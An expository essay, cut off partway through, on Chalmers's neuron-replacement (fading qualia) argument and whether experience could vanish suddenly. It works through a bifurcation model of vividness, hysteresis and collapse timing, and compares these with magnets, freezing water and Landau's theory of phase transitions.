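# Gradual Change and Sudden Transitions in Complex Systems and Thought Experiments

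## The neuron-replacement argument and its assumption of smooth change

In an argument from gradual change, someone considers a system in which one feature changes in small steps, and infers that whatever depends on that feature must also change in small steps. The inference often works, as when another spoonful of sugar makes tea slightly sweeter. But physicists, ecologists and biologists know of many systems in which a long series of small changes has almost no effect and one more transforms the whole system. Philosophers have relied on gradual change in some of their best-known thought experiments, and critics have responded with examples from the sciences.

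In this comparison, the *control parameter* is the quantity that somebody changes slowly or in small steps, such as the amount of sugar. The *response* is the quantity whose resulting behaviour is in question, such as the sweetness.

In the most famous argument of this type, the control parameter is the number of a person's neurons replaced by silicon chips, and the response is the person's conscious experience. Most later writers discuss the version that the philosopher Chalmers (1995) gave in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

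Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. A description of a functional organization lists the system's components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's output depend on the current states and inputs. It leaves out what the components are made of. The grain is fine enough when the organization determines everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share the same functional organization at this grain and are in corresponding states at the time.

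### From a brain to Robot, one neuron at a time

Chalmers starts by assuming that the principle is false and looks for problems that follow. He supposes that biochemistry matters in its own right, and imagines a functional isomorph of himself, called Robot, with chips in place of neurons. In this scenario, Robot talks and acts as he does but has no experience.

The argument places a series of systems between the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital form, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. The rest of the brain therefore receives the same signals as before. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and because the chips can exchange digital signals directly, they need no converters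 between them. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. If glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, also do relevant work, chips replace them too. Every system in the series has the same organization, so they all behave in the same way.

Chalmers imagines a basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and perhaps a throbbing headache. The person at one end of the series experiences all of this vividly. Suppose that Robot, at the other end, experiences none of it. Experience must then disappear somewhere along the series, and Chalmers sees two ways this could happen. It could weaken gradually until nothing remains, which he calls *fading qualia*, or it could be fully present in one system and gone in the next, which he calls *suddenly disappearing qualia*. He argues that both are very implausible. If so, the supposition that Robot has no experience is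 implausible too, and Robot is conscious.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a course handout (Speaks, 2018), reduces Chalmers's argument to two premises. The first is that if a functional isomorph without experience is possible, then fading qualia are possible. The second is that fading qualia are not possible. The first premise assumes smooth change, since it is true only if experience cannot vanish all at once. A critic who thinks experience can vanish all at once will reject that premise, regardless of what Chalmers says fading would be like.

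The conclusion concerns what is possible under the actual laws of nature, so Chalmers is claiming a lawful connection between organization and experience. He does not claim that experience is nothing more than organization. The law would cover any system with the right organization, including one made of water-pipes or a whole population of people passing messages, but it would not show that anybody can build such a system. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle remains true even if the laws of nature allow no functional isomorph of a brain without neurons, glia and the like. The argument therefore supports the conditional claim that if a silicon isomorph of a conscious brain can exist, it has the same experiences. It does not cover machines that act like people but have a different organization inside. Chalmers presents it as a plausibility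 argument, not a proof.

He did not invent the scenario, and credits several earlier writers. Zenon Pylyshyn described it in 1980 in a comment on John Searle's claim that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Pylyshyn wrote that if chips with the right inputs and outputs replaced more and more of your brain cells, then on Searle's view you would go on speaking just as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. He thought this consequence astonishing and counted it against Searle. Steven Savitt took up the theme in 1982, also in response to Searle, and Tom Cuda followed in 1985 with a paper titled *Against Neural Chauvinism*. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle himself was willing to accept that experience might slowly shrink to nothing as the chips went in, while behaviour stayed the same. In his version, you know what is happening. Doctors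 hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, outside your control, answer "I see a red object in front of me."

### Joe, who is wrong about everything he feels

Chalmers's case against fading rests on a system about halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe. Joe's experience is much weaker than the original person's but has not gone. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as a mild twinge. Yet Joe has the same organization as the original person, so he exclaims over the brilliant uniforms and complains about the noise. He also judges that his experience is vivid, in every process that could count as forming a judgement, but he is mistaken about all of it and has no way to find out.

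Chalmers objects that this clashes with what we know of conscious beings, not that it is contradictory. Conscious beings can generally judge their own experience reasonably well when they are attentive and rational. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when somebody falls asleep, but the person's functioning fades with it, and a drowsy person does not claim to be wide awake. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

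Searle's patient seems to offer a way out, since he has true beliefs about his fading experience but cannot voice them. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could support these beliefs. The remaining neurons are a subset of those that supported his ordinary thoughts, and they fire exactly as they would have without the replacement. A change from enjoying the game to silent horror should correspond to some change in processing, which the thought experiment rules out. This seems right, at least for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on what the brain does.

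The case against Joe himself is less secure. Mogensen relays an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks one can naturally describe Joe as suffering from a pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Replying that Joe must be healthy because he functions like a healthy person assumes that function settles the matter, which is the point in dispute. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, raises a related worry. The argument addresses people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore do not yet trust Robot's reports of vivid experience. When a system some way back along the series makes the same reports, they could extend their trust in the original person forward or their distrust of Robot backward, and nothing in the set-up favours either. Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to expect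 mistaken reports. If whatever part of the brain does the introspecting gets the same signals from a silicon visual area as from a living one, it will report red experience whether or not there is any.

So a critic of Chalmers may be able to accept fading. But sudden loss is also attractive because it involves no one like Joe. Each system in the series either has the full experience and is right about it, or has none. The robot-like systems without experience still say false things about it, but Chalmers allows that this is easier to accept, since in a sense "there is nobody in there to be wrong." Aides argues in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that the absurdity Chalmers finds in fading therefore does not apply to sudden loss, so his argument is unconvincing unless he can exclude sudden loss on separate grounds.

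### The reasons against a sudden loss

Chalmers deals with sudden loss in one paragraph and a footnote. He has several reasons.

One reason to doubt that experience would vanish suddenly is that the cut-off would be arbitrary. If experience vanished at one particular replacement, there would be no obvious reason for this to happen at 50 percent of neurons rather than 25. Schwitzgebel, who agrees that sudden loss is implausible, argues that a difference of a single neuron rarely has dramatic effects unless it cascades into larger differences, and that consciousness seems to belong to large assemblies of neurons that tolerate small changes. Replacing a neuron in this series cannot start a cascade of neural activity, because the chip sends exactly the signals the neuron would have sent. Still, a threshold looks arbitrary mainly because we lack a theory that predicts one, and nobody understands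 consciousness well enough to know whether an adequate theory would.

Another reason to doubt that experience would vanish suddenly is that the crucial neuron could be put back. Switching between the neuron and its chip would then make a whole field of experience vanish and return on demand, which Chalmers finds close to bizarre. Mogensen notes that this argument appears in the 1995 paper but not in the book version of the following year, and doubts that it is strong. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of discrete frames with gaps between them. If they are right, experience already stops and restarts many times a day, and people don't notice because they aren't conscious during the gaps.

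Chalmers also points out that the replacement could proceed in steps smaller than a neuron. Surgeons with fine enough tools could replace the crucial neuron part by part, and the cut-off would then fall somewhere inside it. Eventually, the exchange of a few molecules would separate a rich experience of a basketball game from no experience at all, which makes the cut-off look stranger. The smaller steps also provide cases between one neuron replacement and the next in which to look for intermediate experience. There are no such cases if neurons are only replaced whole.

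Chalmers's longest argument against a sudden loss of conscious experience concerns the laws of nature. Such a loss, he writes, would mean "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature unlike those we find anywhere else." He expected readers who know some physics to object, and he answers them in a footnote.

In a footnote, Chalmers grants the objector that in nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems whose effects are not proportional to their causes, a small change in one magnitude can produce a large change in another. But the dependence is still continuous, he says, so there will be intermediate cases in which the dependent magnitude takes intermediate values. If experience behaved this way, the series would contain faded experiences like Joe's. Such sensitivity, he explains, generally arises when more basic, gradual dependencies compound one another. In every fundamental law known so far,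 one magnitude depends continuously on another, "and there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity." He concludes that suddenly disappearing qualia, unlike anything in nonlinear dynamics, would need brute discontinuities in the fundamental laws.

Some sound mathematics supports this. A response depends continuously on a control parameter if sufficiently small changes in the parameter keep the response as close as desired to its present value. If *y* depends continuously on *x*, and *z* on *y*, then *z* depends continuously on *x*, and the same holds for any finite chain. The book version, which Aides quotes, is slightly more precise than the paper because it refers to the dependence of one magnitude on "another continuous magnitude". This wording excludes whole-number counts of neurons, which makes the smaller steps inside a neuron even more necessary.

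An invented example shows how far continuity reaches. Let *x* be the share of neurons replaced, from 0 to 1, and let the vividness of experience be

*v* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*x* − 0.5))).

This is a smooth curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the halfway point, and the number *k* sets how sharply it falls. Vividness drops from 99 percent to 1 percent over a stretch of about 9.2/*k*. With *k* at 1,000, that is under one percent of the brain, which looks like a sudden drop on a graph. But Chalmers puts the brain at about a hundred billion neurons, so the drop spans some 920 million replacements, with a slightly different Joe at each. If *k* is nearly a trillion, the entire drop fits inside a single neuron. This is compatible with continuity, which guarantees only that the intermediate experiences would occur if that neuron were replaced bit by bit.

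Aides questions why experience should follow the pattern of physical law. Chalmers holds that nobody could predict consciousness from the facts of physics, and if he is right, physics may be a poor guide to how consciousness disappears. This objection weakens the footnote's argument but does not refute it. The laws that connect brains to experience could be unlike every other law we know, but having to assume this counts against a view, and Chalmers claims to show only that.

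### Four things "abrupt" can mean

Whether the footnote succeeds depends on which kind of abruptness a critic means. People use "sudden" and "abrupt" for at least four different things, and scientific examples are much easier to find for some of them than for others.

A *discontinuous law* is a rule that assigns very different results to cases that differ by arbitrarily small amounts. With postage, for example, a letter at the weight limit costs one price and a slightly heavier letter costs the next price up, with no price in between. The price list fully explains this jump, and no hidden process smooths it. Chalmers claims that no known fundamental law of nature is discontinuous in this way, and that a sudden loss of experience would require one that is.

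A *steep change* is a large but continuous change in the response over a narrow range of the control parameter. In some showers, for example, nearly the whole range from cold to scalding lies within a few millimetres of the tap's travel, but careful adjustment can still produce every temperature in between. The curve for *v* above shows a steep change. The footnote deals with this case adequately, since a steep change in experience is fading qualia over a short stretch of the series.

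A change can also be *fast in time*. Someone who spins a dimmer knob from full to off darkens the room in a tenth of a second, although the lamp can hold any brightness and would dim over an hour if they turned the knob slowly enough. Speed describes how the response changes from one moment to the next. The replacement argument compares each system in the series with its neighbour, so it does not matter whether the surgeons take an afternoon or a century.

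The remaining kind involves *settled states*, which are states a system returns to after a small disturbance. Mathematicians call them stable fixed points. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in one. If you press very slowly on an old-fashioned toggle light switch, the lever gives a little, and it springs back if you let go. If you press slightly harder, it flips to the other side and stays there. The push is the control parameter and the lever's resting position is the response. The response makes a *jump*, meaning that it skips intermediate values, because no push, however finely you adjust it, leaves the lever at rest in the middle. Yet every force on the lever varies smoothly, and the lever passes through the middle as it flips. A jump can also be slow, since a switch packed in cold honey would take several minutes to flip and still end up in the same place.

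The footnote's slogan needs a qualification. A finite chain of continuous dependencies is always continuous, as Chalmers says, but the state in which a process would settle if it ran without limit can change discontinuously. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 is squared repeatedly. Each squaring is a continuous operation. If the starting number is 1, the result stays at 1. If it is 0.99, the result is about 0.00003 after ten squarings, and any starting number below 1 eventually leads towards 0. The final resting value therefore jumps at 1. Chalmers could fairly answer that nothing in nature runs for ever, and that after any finite number of squarings the result still varies continuously with the starting number. Mogensen defends him differently, on the ground that stability is arguably not a magnitude, so a sudden change in which states are stable does not contradict a claim about how magnitudes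 depend on one another. On that view the footnote is correct as it stands, but it leaves open whether the presence of experience depends on the momentary value of some quantity in the brain or on the state into which the brain settles. A mathematical reply to Chalmers tries to use that open question.

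## A model in which experience collapses at a threshold

In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez (2024) reply to Chalmers by challenging a broader assumption. Philosophers often make what they call a gradualist assumption, that a phenomenon can change abruptly only if the lower-level phenomena it depends on also change abruptly. They concede that this is strictly correct wherever the dependence is expressed by continuous dynamical equations, which give a system's rate of change at each moment. But they think philosophers are often wrong to rely on it. Many systems change for a comparatively short time and then stay close to a settled state, so people describing them mostly want to know where they settle. An infinitesimal change in the control parameter can make a settled state disappear. They think Chalmers overlooked this when he argued that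 experience could not vanish suddenly.

The general claim about settled states is standard mathematics. In the textbook *Introduction to the Mathematics of Climate*, McGehee (2023) takes an equation for how a system's state changes, finds a settled state at one setting of the parameters, and asks what happens to it when the parameters change. Usually it shifts only a little. At certain parameter values, though, settled states appear, vanish or lose their stability, and mathematicians call such a change a *bifurcation*. The toggle switch goes through a bifurcation when it flips. Sebastián and Martínez add the suggestion that conscious experience might do the same as chips replace neurons.

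### An equation for vividness

They illustrate it with an imagined person whose vividness of experience, *H*, obeys the following equation, which Mogensen reproduces in a footnote:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

The left-hand side is the rate at which *H* changes over time. The control parameter, *L*, corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. "Active" must mean living here, since the chips are as active as the neurons they replaced. *L* is best thought of as a rescaled count that drops by the same tiny amount with each replacement, because the collapse happens at a negative value of *L* and a raw count can't be negative.

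The *H*³ term makes experience reinforce itself, so the more vivid it is, the faster it grows. The *H*⁵ term limits this growth because it is smaller than *H*³ when *H* is below 1 and larger when *H* is above 1. The *LH* term increases vividness while *L* is positive and reduces it once *L* is negative. As the replacement proceeds, this reduction gets stronger, and for a while the self-reinforcement offsets it.

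To find where *H* can come to rest, set the right-hand side to zero and take out a factor of *H*:

*H*(*L* + *H*² − *H*⁴) = 0.

One solution is *H* = 0, which means no experience. The others satisfy *H*⁴ − *H*² − *L* = 0. This is a quadratic equation in *H*², so

*H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)) / 2.

If *L* is below −1/4, the number under the root is negative and there are no such solutions. If *L* is between −1/4 and 0, both signs give a positive value of *H*. If *L* is above 0, only the plus sign does. (Negative values of *H* also solve the equation but mean nothing as degrees of vividness.)

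These solutions are fixed points, where *H* would stay if nothing disturbed it. A fixed point is a settled state only if it is also stable, which depends on the slope of the right-hand side with respect to *H*, *L* + 3*H*² − 5*H*⁴. If the slope is negative at the fixed point, *H* falls back after a small push upwards. If it is positive, *H* moves further away.

At *H* = 0 the slope is *L*, so having no experience is a settled state when *L* is negative and an unstable one when *L* is positive. At the other fixed points, *L* equals *H*⁴ − *H*², so the slope is 2*H*²(1 − 2*H*²), which is negative when *H*² is more than one half. The plus sign in the formula gives an *H*² above one half, so the upper fixed point is a settled state. The minus sign gives an *H*² below one half, so the lower fixed point is unstable and acts as a tipping point. *H* climbs to the upper state if it starts just above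 this point and sinks to zero if it starts just below.

| *L* | Upper settled state | Tipping point | Is *H* = 0 a settled state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.099 | none | no |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | no |
| −0.09 | 0.949 | 0.316 | yes |
| −0.16 | 0.894 | 0.447 | yes |
| −0.21 | 0.837 | 0.548 | yes |
| −0.24 | 0.775 | 0.632 | yes |
| −0.25 | 0.707 (on the point of vanishing) | 0.707 | yes |
| below −0.25 | none | none | yes |

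As *L* falls, the upper state and the tipping point move closer together until they meet at *L* = −1/4, where *H* is about 0.707. Below that value of *L*, neither exists. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation* because the curve of fixed points, plotted against *L*, folds back on itself there. Zero is then the only state left, so a brain that was resting in the upper state must settle there. Sebastián and Martínez write that the system "falls off a cliff" and experience "is suddenly extinguished". The settled value of *H* jumps from about 0.707 to 0, even though every term in the equation is smooth.

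The table also shows that experience weakens before it collapses, which is less helpful to them. By the time *L* reaches −1/4, *H* has lost 29 percent of its value at *L* = 0, and the loss speeds up near the end. Between −0.24 and −0.25 it falls by 0.068, almost two-thirds of what it lost between 0 and −0.16. So just before the collapse there is a person whose experience has settled at about 0.7 and who insists, like Joe, that the uniforms are as bright as ever.

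The first premise in Speaks's handout is that if an isomorph without experience is possible, so are fading qualia. Both are possible in this model, so it is not a counterexample. Sebastián and Martínez could answer that *H* is only one way of scaling vividness, and that felt brightness might level off above 0.7. They could also pick an equation with a smaller fade before the collapse. It is easier to believe that someone could be mistaken about losing a few percent of their vividness than that Joe could mistake a distant rumble for a roar. But the model as it stands includes some fading before the collapse, so anyone who finds all fading absurd has reason to reject it.

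### Putting the neuron back

The brain is *bistable* when *L* is between −1/4 and 0, meaning that it has two settled states under the same conditions, one with fairly vivid experience and one with none. Its state depends on its history. If surgeons replace neurons one by one, *H* stays in the upper state until *L* reaches −1/4. If they then put the neurons back, *H* stays near zero until *L* rises above 0. This difference between the switching points on the way down and on the way up is called *hysteresis*, and biologists have measured it in living systems.

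Contrary to Chalmers's objection, surgeons in this model could not make experience blink on and off by swapping the decisive neuron and its chip, because the collapse shows hysteresis. If they restore the neuron after the collapse is complete, *L* returns to just above −1/4, but *H* stays close to zero because it is below the tipping point there, about 0.707. To bring experience back, they must raise *L* by a further quarter of a unit. If replacing the whole brain lowers *L* by one unit, this means restoring 25 billion of the hundred billion neurons Chalmers assumes. Even then *H* needs a slight disturbance to start growing, because zero is a fixed point at every value of *L*.

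If the surgeons restore the neuron early enough in the collapse, *H* is still above the tipping point and climbs back to where it was. However often they repeated this, *H* would hover around 0.707, so it would not blink on and off in this case either.

So the model disposes of the blinking objection, but it makes consciousness depend on a brain's history. Suppose two brains with *L* at −0.2 have the same neurons and chips in the same places, are organized in the same way, and produce the same behavior. Surgeons made one by replacing neurons in an ordinary person and the other by putting neurons back into Robot. The first has a vividness of about 0.85 and the second has none. People who resist Chalmers's principle usually do so because they think the material matters, but in this model even organization and material together don't determine whether anyone is conscious.

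At *L* = −0.2, the tipping point is about 0.53. If the first person's experience fell below that for an unrelated reason, such as a faint, the equation, taken literally, implies that they would get up and go on talking about the basketball game while feeling nothing. Their experience would not return until surgeons restored a fifth of the brain's neurons. The equation was not meant as a theory of fainting, but bistability would have similarly odd effects in any model that used it to explain the sudden loss.

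### How long the collapse takes

Sebastián and Martínez describe the move to *H* = 0 as quick. Whether it is quick depends on how far *L* has gone past the threshold, which can be calculated from the equation. The calculation below is this report's own and does not come from either side of the debate.

Call the overshoot *m*, so that *L* = −1/4 − *m*. The equation then becomes

d*H*/d*t* = −*H*[(*H*² − ½)² + *m*].

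Both terms inside the bracket are positive or zero, so *H* falls everywhere and the upper settled state is gone. But near where that state used to be, *H*² is close to one half and almost nothing but *m* is left in the bracket, so *H* falls very slowly there if *m* is tiny.

To find out for how long, let *x* = *H*² − ½. Then d*x*/d*t* = −2*H*²(*x*² + *m*), and since 2*H*² is about 1 in the slow region,

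d*x*/d*t* ≈ −(*x*² + *m*).

The solution is *x* = −√*m* · tan(√*m* · *t*), with time measured from the moment when *x* is zero. The tangent goes from one extreme to the other while √*m* · *t* runs from −π/2 to π/2, so the whole passage takes about

*T* ≈ π/√*m*.

The approximation is good. For an overshoot of 0.01 it gives 31 time units, and the full equation takes 35 to bring *H* from 1 down to 0.1. For an overshoot of 0.0001 the figures are 314 and 319.

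If a hundred billion replacements span one unit of *L*, one neuron too many overshoots the threshold by at most 10⁻¹¹, and the formula gives about a million time units (about 920,000 with the often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons). A brain resting exactly at the threshold takes half as long because it has only the second half of the passage ahead of it. Smaller steps make the wait longer. If the surgeons replace the decisive neuron in a hundred parts and stop at the first part that crosses the threshold, the collapse takes ten times as long. Chalmers suggested dividing the neuron in this way, but in this model doing so reveals no settled state with intermediate experience.

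*H* stays very close to 0.707 for almost all of the million time units, and the fall from 0.70 to 0.10 takes only about 110. If a time unit is a millisecond, the patient's experience stalls for about a quarter of an hour and then mostly disappears in a tenth of a second. If a time unit is a second, the stall lasts for more than a week and the fall takes about two minutes. Mogensen is therefore right to object that nobody can call the change rapid or slow, in any intuitive sense, without further assumptions.

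If the surgeons continue at one neuron per time unit instead of waiting, the overshoot grows steadily. Solving the same approximate equation with a growing *m* shows that *H* then collapses about 11,000 neurons after the threshold. Anyone watching *H* would attribute the collapse to the neuron being operated on at that moment, rather than the one that crossed the threshold.

Noise would change both the timing and the speed of the collapse. Activity in real brains fluctuates, and close to the threshold a very small fluctuation can carry *H* past the tipping point. *H* is like a ball in a valley, with a ridge between it and the slope down to zero. When *L* is a distance *d* above the threshold, the height of the ridge is (2/3)*d*^(3/2). At *L* = 0 this is about 0.083. A million neurons before the threshold, *d* is 0.00001, and the ridge is about four million times lower than at *L* = 0. With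 any appreciable noise, the collapse would probably come well before *L* reached −1/4, and at a different neuron in each run of the experiment. Noise would also shorten the long stall past the threshold, so the figure of a million time units, though correct for the noiseless equation, would be a poor forecast for a brain.

In a noisy version of the model, no single neuron is decisive. Each replacement slightly raises the chance that experience will collapse within, say, the next hour, so this chance changes smoothly along the series. This weakens the objection that a single neuron could not matter so much. The model still involves a collapse, however, because an individual brain ends up in one state or the other.

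The long stall raises a different problem for Sebastián and Martínez. They focus on settled states because systems spend most of their time near them, after short transitions. But the transition is longest just past the threshold, so their reason for ignoring it is weakest for the replacement that is supposed to extinguish experience.

### Does the model answer Chalmers?

Chalmers claims in a footnote that a sudden loss of experience would need discontinuous fundamental laws. Mogensen thinks, for several reasons, that the model does not refute this claim, though he wants to defend the possibility of sudden loss with a different argument.

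He complains first that Sebastián and Martínez offer no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like theirs, and merely assert that nobody should assume otherwise. This is true, and a small change to the equation shows how much depends on the choice. Take

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* − *H*³.

This equation is also nonlinear and has a bifurcation at *L* = 0, but its settled state for positive *L* is *H* = √*L*. Vividness is 0.5 when *L* is 0.25, 0.1 when *L* is 0.01, and 0.01 when *L* is 0.0001, and it reaches zero exactly when *L* does. Experience fades through every intermediate value, as Chalmers said it would. The collapse in the original equation comes from the self-reinforcing *H*³ term, and no one has shown that experience reinforces itself in this way.

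The model also leaves open where in the series the threshold falls. If replacing the whole brain lowers *L* by one unit, experience collapses a quarter of the way through for a brain that starts at *L* = 0, halfway through for one that starts at 0.25, and three-quarters of the way through for one that starts at 0.5. The equation explains why there is a cut-off, but its position depends on the choice of scale for *L*, so the arbitrariness Chalmers objected to remains.

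Despite this objection, the reply can still refute the footnote's claim about what sudden loss would require. One coherent example without that requirement is enough, whether or not the example is true of brains. The objection would be decisive if Sebastián and Martínez had wanted to show that experience probably would collapse. But Chalmers argued only that sudden loss was implausible, and the equation removes one reason for thinking so without giving any reason to think sudden loss is plausible.

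Mogensen also points out that *H* still evolves continuously from a positive value to zero. A defender might answer that this confuses change over time with change along the series, because a brain's *H* passes through values on its way down at which no system in the series settles. The answer is fair as long as every system has unlimited time to settle.

If time is limited, Mogensen's point is stronger than it looks. Suppose that each system in the series starts with *H* = 1 and that someone examines them all after 1,000 time units. The systems far past the threshold have almost no experience, and those only slightly past it are still stalled near 0.707. Between them, the systems roughly 800,000 to a million neurons past the threshold cover the range of vividness from 0.7 down to 0.1. These are nearly 200,000 Joes, each slightly different from the next and each insisting that his experience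 is vivid. If the examiner waits longer, the band narrows, and eventually it spans less than one neuron. But at any given time *H* depends continuously on *L*, as stated in the footnote.

Each of these Joes is badly wrong about his experience for only about a hundred time units. Perhaps a rational being could be this mistaken for a tenth of a second without seriously challenging what anyone believes about consciousness, but two minutes would be harder to accept. Chalmers based his case against Joe on a regularity about conscious beings in general, and a brief exception to it is less troubling than a permanent one. So the model makes Joe less of a problem, but only if the time unit is short, and the equation doesn't determine its length.

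Mogensen's remaining point is that stability is arguably not a magnitude, which would put the model outside the footnote's scope. But the value at which *H* settles seems to be a magnitude, since it is a number like any other, and it jumps from 0.707 to 0. The footnote's claim that continuity cannot be compounded into discontinuity is right if only a person's vividness at a moment counts as a magnitude, but wrong if their vividness "after things have settled down" counts too. Ordinary scientific practice does not favour the stricter reading, since a chemist who reports the final temperature of a mixture is reporting a magnitude.

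For consciousness, however, the moment matters, because someone who is in pain for two seconds is in pain, whether or not the state would have lasted. Mogensen uses this against a possible repair, on which a person is conscious only when some variable is at a stable value. He argues that the variable cannot be *H*, because *H* measures vividness, and if it is above zero the person is having an experience, stable or not. It would have to be another variable, whose stability is necessary for being conscious at that time. That stability would have to change abruptly as the amount of neural matter shrinks, even though every chip and neuron keeps sending the signals it would have sent anyway. Mogensen cannot see what such a variable would be, and Sebastián and Martínez's equation does not provide one.

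## Freezing water and magnets

Sebastián and Martínez invented an equation to show that smooth laws can produce a jump. Freezing water seems to be a natural example. Freezing is a *phase transition*, a change in the collective state of very many interacting parts. No molecule freezes on its own, and the forces between molecules vary smoothly with distance, yet a slight drop in temperature can turn liquid water solid.

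*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) divides phase transitions into two kinds. In a *first-order* transition, a basic quantity such as density jumps as the temperature or pressure changes. In a *continuous* transition, the quantity starts to change abruptly but doesn't skip any values. Freezing and boiling are first-order. A heated magnet loses its magnetism through a continuous transition, which is easier to analyze.

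### Heating a magnet

Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny bar magnet, which physicists call a spin. In the Ising model, the simplest model of a magnet, the spins sit on a grid and each points either up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so they tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. The magnetization, *m*, is the average direction of the spins, which is 1 if they all point up, −1 if they all point down, and 0 if they are evenly split.

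A single spin responds smoothly to a magnetic field. If *h* is the strength of the field relative to the temperature, the spin's average direction is tanh *h*, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. To get from one spin to many, the physicist Pierre Weiss made an approximation now known as mean-field theory, which treats each neighbour of a spin as if it always had the average value *m*. With no outside field, the neighbours then act on the spin like a field of strength *m* *T*c/*T*. Here *T* is the temperature, and *T*c is a fixed temperature that depends on how strongly neighbours interact and how many each spin has. Since every spin is in the same position, its average must equal *m*:

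*m* = tanh(*m* *T*c/*T*).

Zero always solves this equation. To see whether another value does, suppose a chance fluctuation makes *m* equal to 0.1. At 1.1 *T*c, the spins respond with an average alignment of only 0.091, so the alignment dies away. At 0.9 *T*c, they respond with 0.111, which produces a still larger response, and the alignment grows until *m* reaches 0.53, where the response equals *m*.

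| *T*/*T*c | Magnetization *m* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.055 |
| 1 and above | 0 |

(Below *T*c, the same value with a minus sign is an equally good solution, with most spins pointing down.)

Just below *T*c, *m* is close to √(3(1 − *T*/*T*c)), a square root like the one in the gentler of the two vividness equations. The graph gets steeper as it approaches *T*c, meets the axis vertically, and then stays at zero. It has a kink at *T*c but no jump, because *m* takes every value between 0 and 1 at some temperature.

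The numbers are approximate because Weiss ignored fluctuations among the neighbours. Kadanoff notes that van der Waals, who developed a similar theory of fluids in 1873, already knew that a cube root fitted the measurements better than a square root. A cube root falls more steeply at the end, but still without a jump. Mean-field theory also wrongly predicts that a single line of spins can be a magnet. In a line, heat always breaks the alignment somewhere, and each break separates the spins on one side from those on the other. In two or three dimensions, many paths connect any two distant spins, so alignment can spread around the breaks.

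Varying the outside field instead of the temperature gives the same magnet a first-order transition. At 0.9 *T*c, a very weak upward field gives a magnetization of about 0.53, and a very weak downward field gives about −0.53. The magnetization jumps from one to the other as the field passes through zero. The jump is smaller at higher temperatures and disappears at *T*c. So the same spins, under the same laws, can produce a jump or a steep change, depending on whether the field or the temperature varies.

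### Ice, water and steam

When water boils at 100 °C, it becomes about 1,600 times less dense. At ordinary pressure, there is no temperature at which water has a stable density halfway between those of the liquid and the steam, so the density jumps. It also jumps when water freezes, but only by about 8 percent.

Freezing also releases *latent heat*. A kilogram of water at 0 °C gives off about 334 kilojoules as it freezes, as much as it gives off in cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C. A freezer needs time to remove this heat, and ice and water coexist while it does. If the control parameter is the heat removed rather than the temperature, the share of ice in the glass rises smoothly from zero to one. But a half-frozen glass contains ordinary ice and ordinary water, with almost nothing in an intermediate state except at the boundary between them.

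The jump also depends on the route. Above about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, liquid water and vapour are no longer distinct. Kadanoff points out that this allows water to go from liquid to vapour without a phase transition. Somebody could compress the liquid, heat it past that point, let the pressure drop and cool it again, and the water would pass through every intermediate density without boiling. So a jump along one series of small steps doesn't show that every series between the same endpoints includes a jump.

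Freezing and melting also show hysteresis. Ice melts at 0 °C, but water can stay liquid below that temperature, which physicists call *supercooling*. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit described the effect in 1724, and purified water can remain liquid down to about −48 °C. Agar, a jelly made from seaweed, melts at 85 °C but sets again only when cooled to between 32 and 40 °C.

Supercooled water stays liquid because ice has to start as a small crystal. Freezing a small ball of water of radius *r* changes the free energy (roughly, the energy after an allowance for disorder) by

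4π*r*²*γ* − (4/3)π*r*³*g*,

where *γ* is the cost per unit area of a boundary between ice and water, and *g* is the gain per unit volume of ice. The cost is larger for small crystals, and growth becomes favourable only when *r* exceeds 2*γ*/*g*. At −10 °C this critical radius is about 5 nanometres, so the crystal needs roughly 20,000 molecules. Smaller crystals usually melt again, while larger ones usually grow. Once a crystal of the critical size forms, a process called *nucleation*, about an eighth of the water freezes quickly, and the latent heat warms the rest to 0 °C.

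A few molecules can start a cascade that freezes a whole glass of supercooled water, which might otherwise have stayed liquid for another hour. In Chalmers's thought experiment, replacing neurons with chips can't start a similar cascade, because each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces.

### Why one kind jumps

In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau published a general theory of phase transitions that shows how the two kinds differ. He wrote the free energy, *F*, as a smooth function of a quantity *x* that distinguishes the phases, such as the magnetization. A large body at a fixed temperature settles at the value of *x* where *F* is lowest, the deepest valley in the graph of *F*. As the temperature changes gradually, so does the shape of the graph.

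In a magnet with no outside field, up and down are equivalent, so *F* can contain only even powers of *x*. With the constants simplified,

*F* = *ax*² + *x*⁴,

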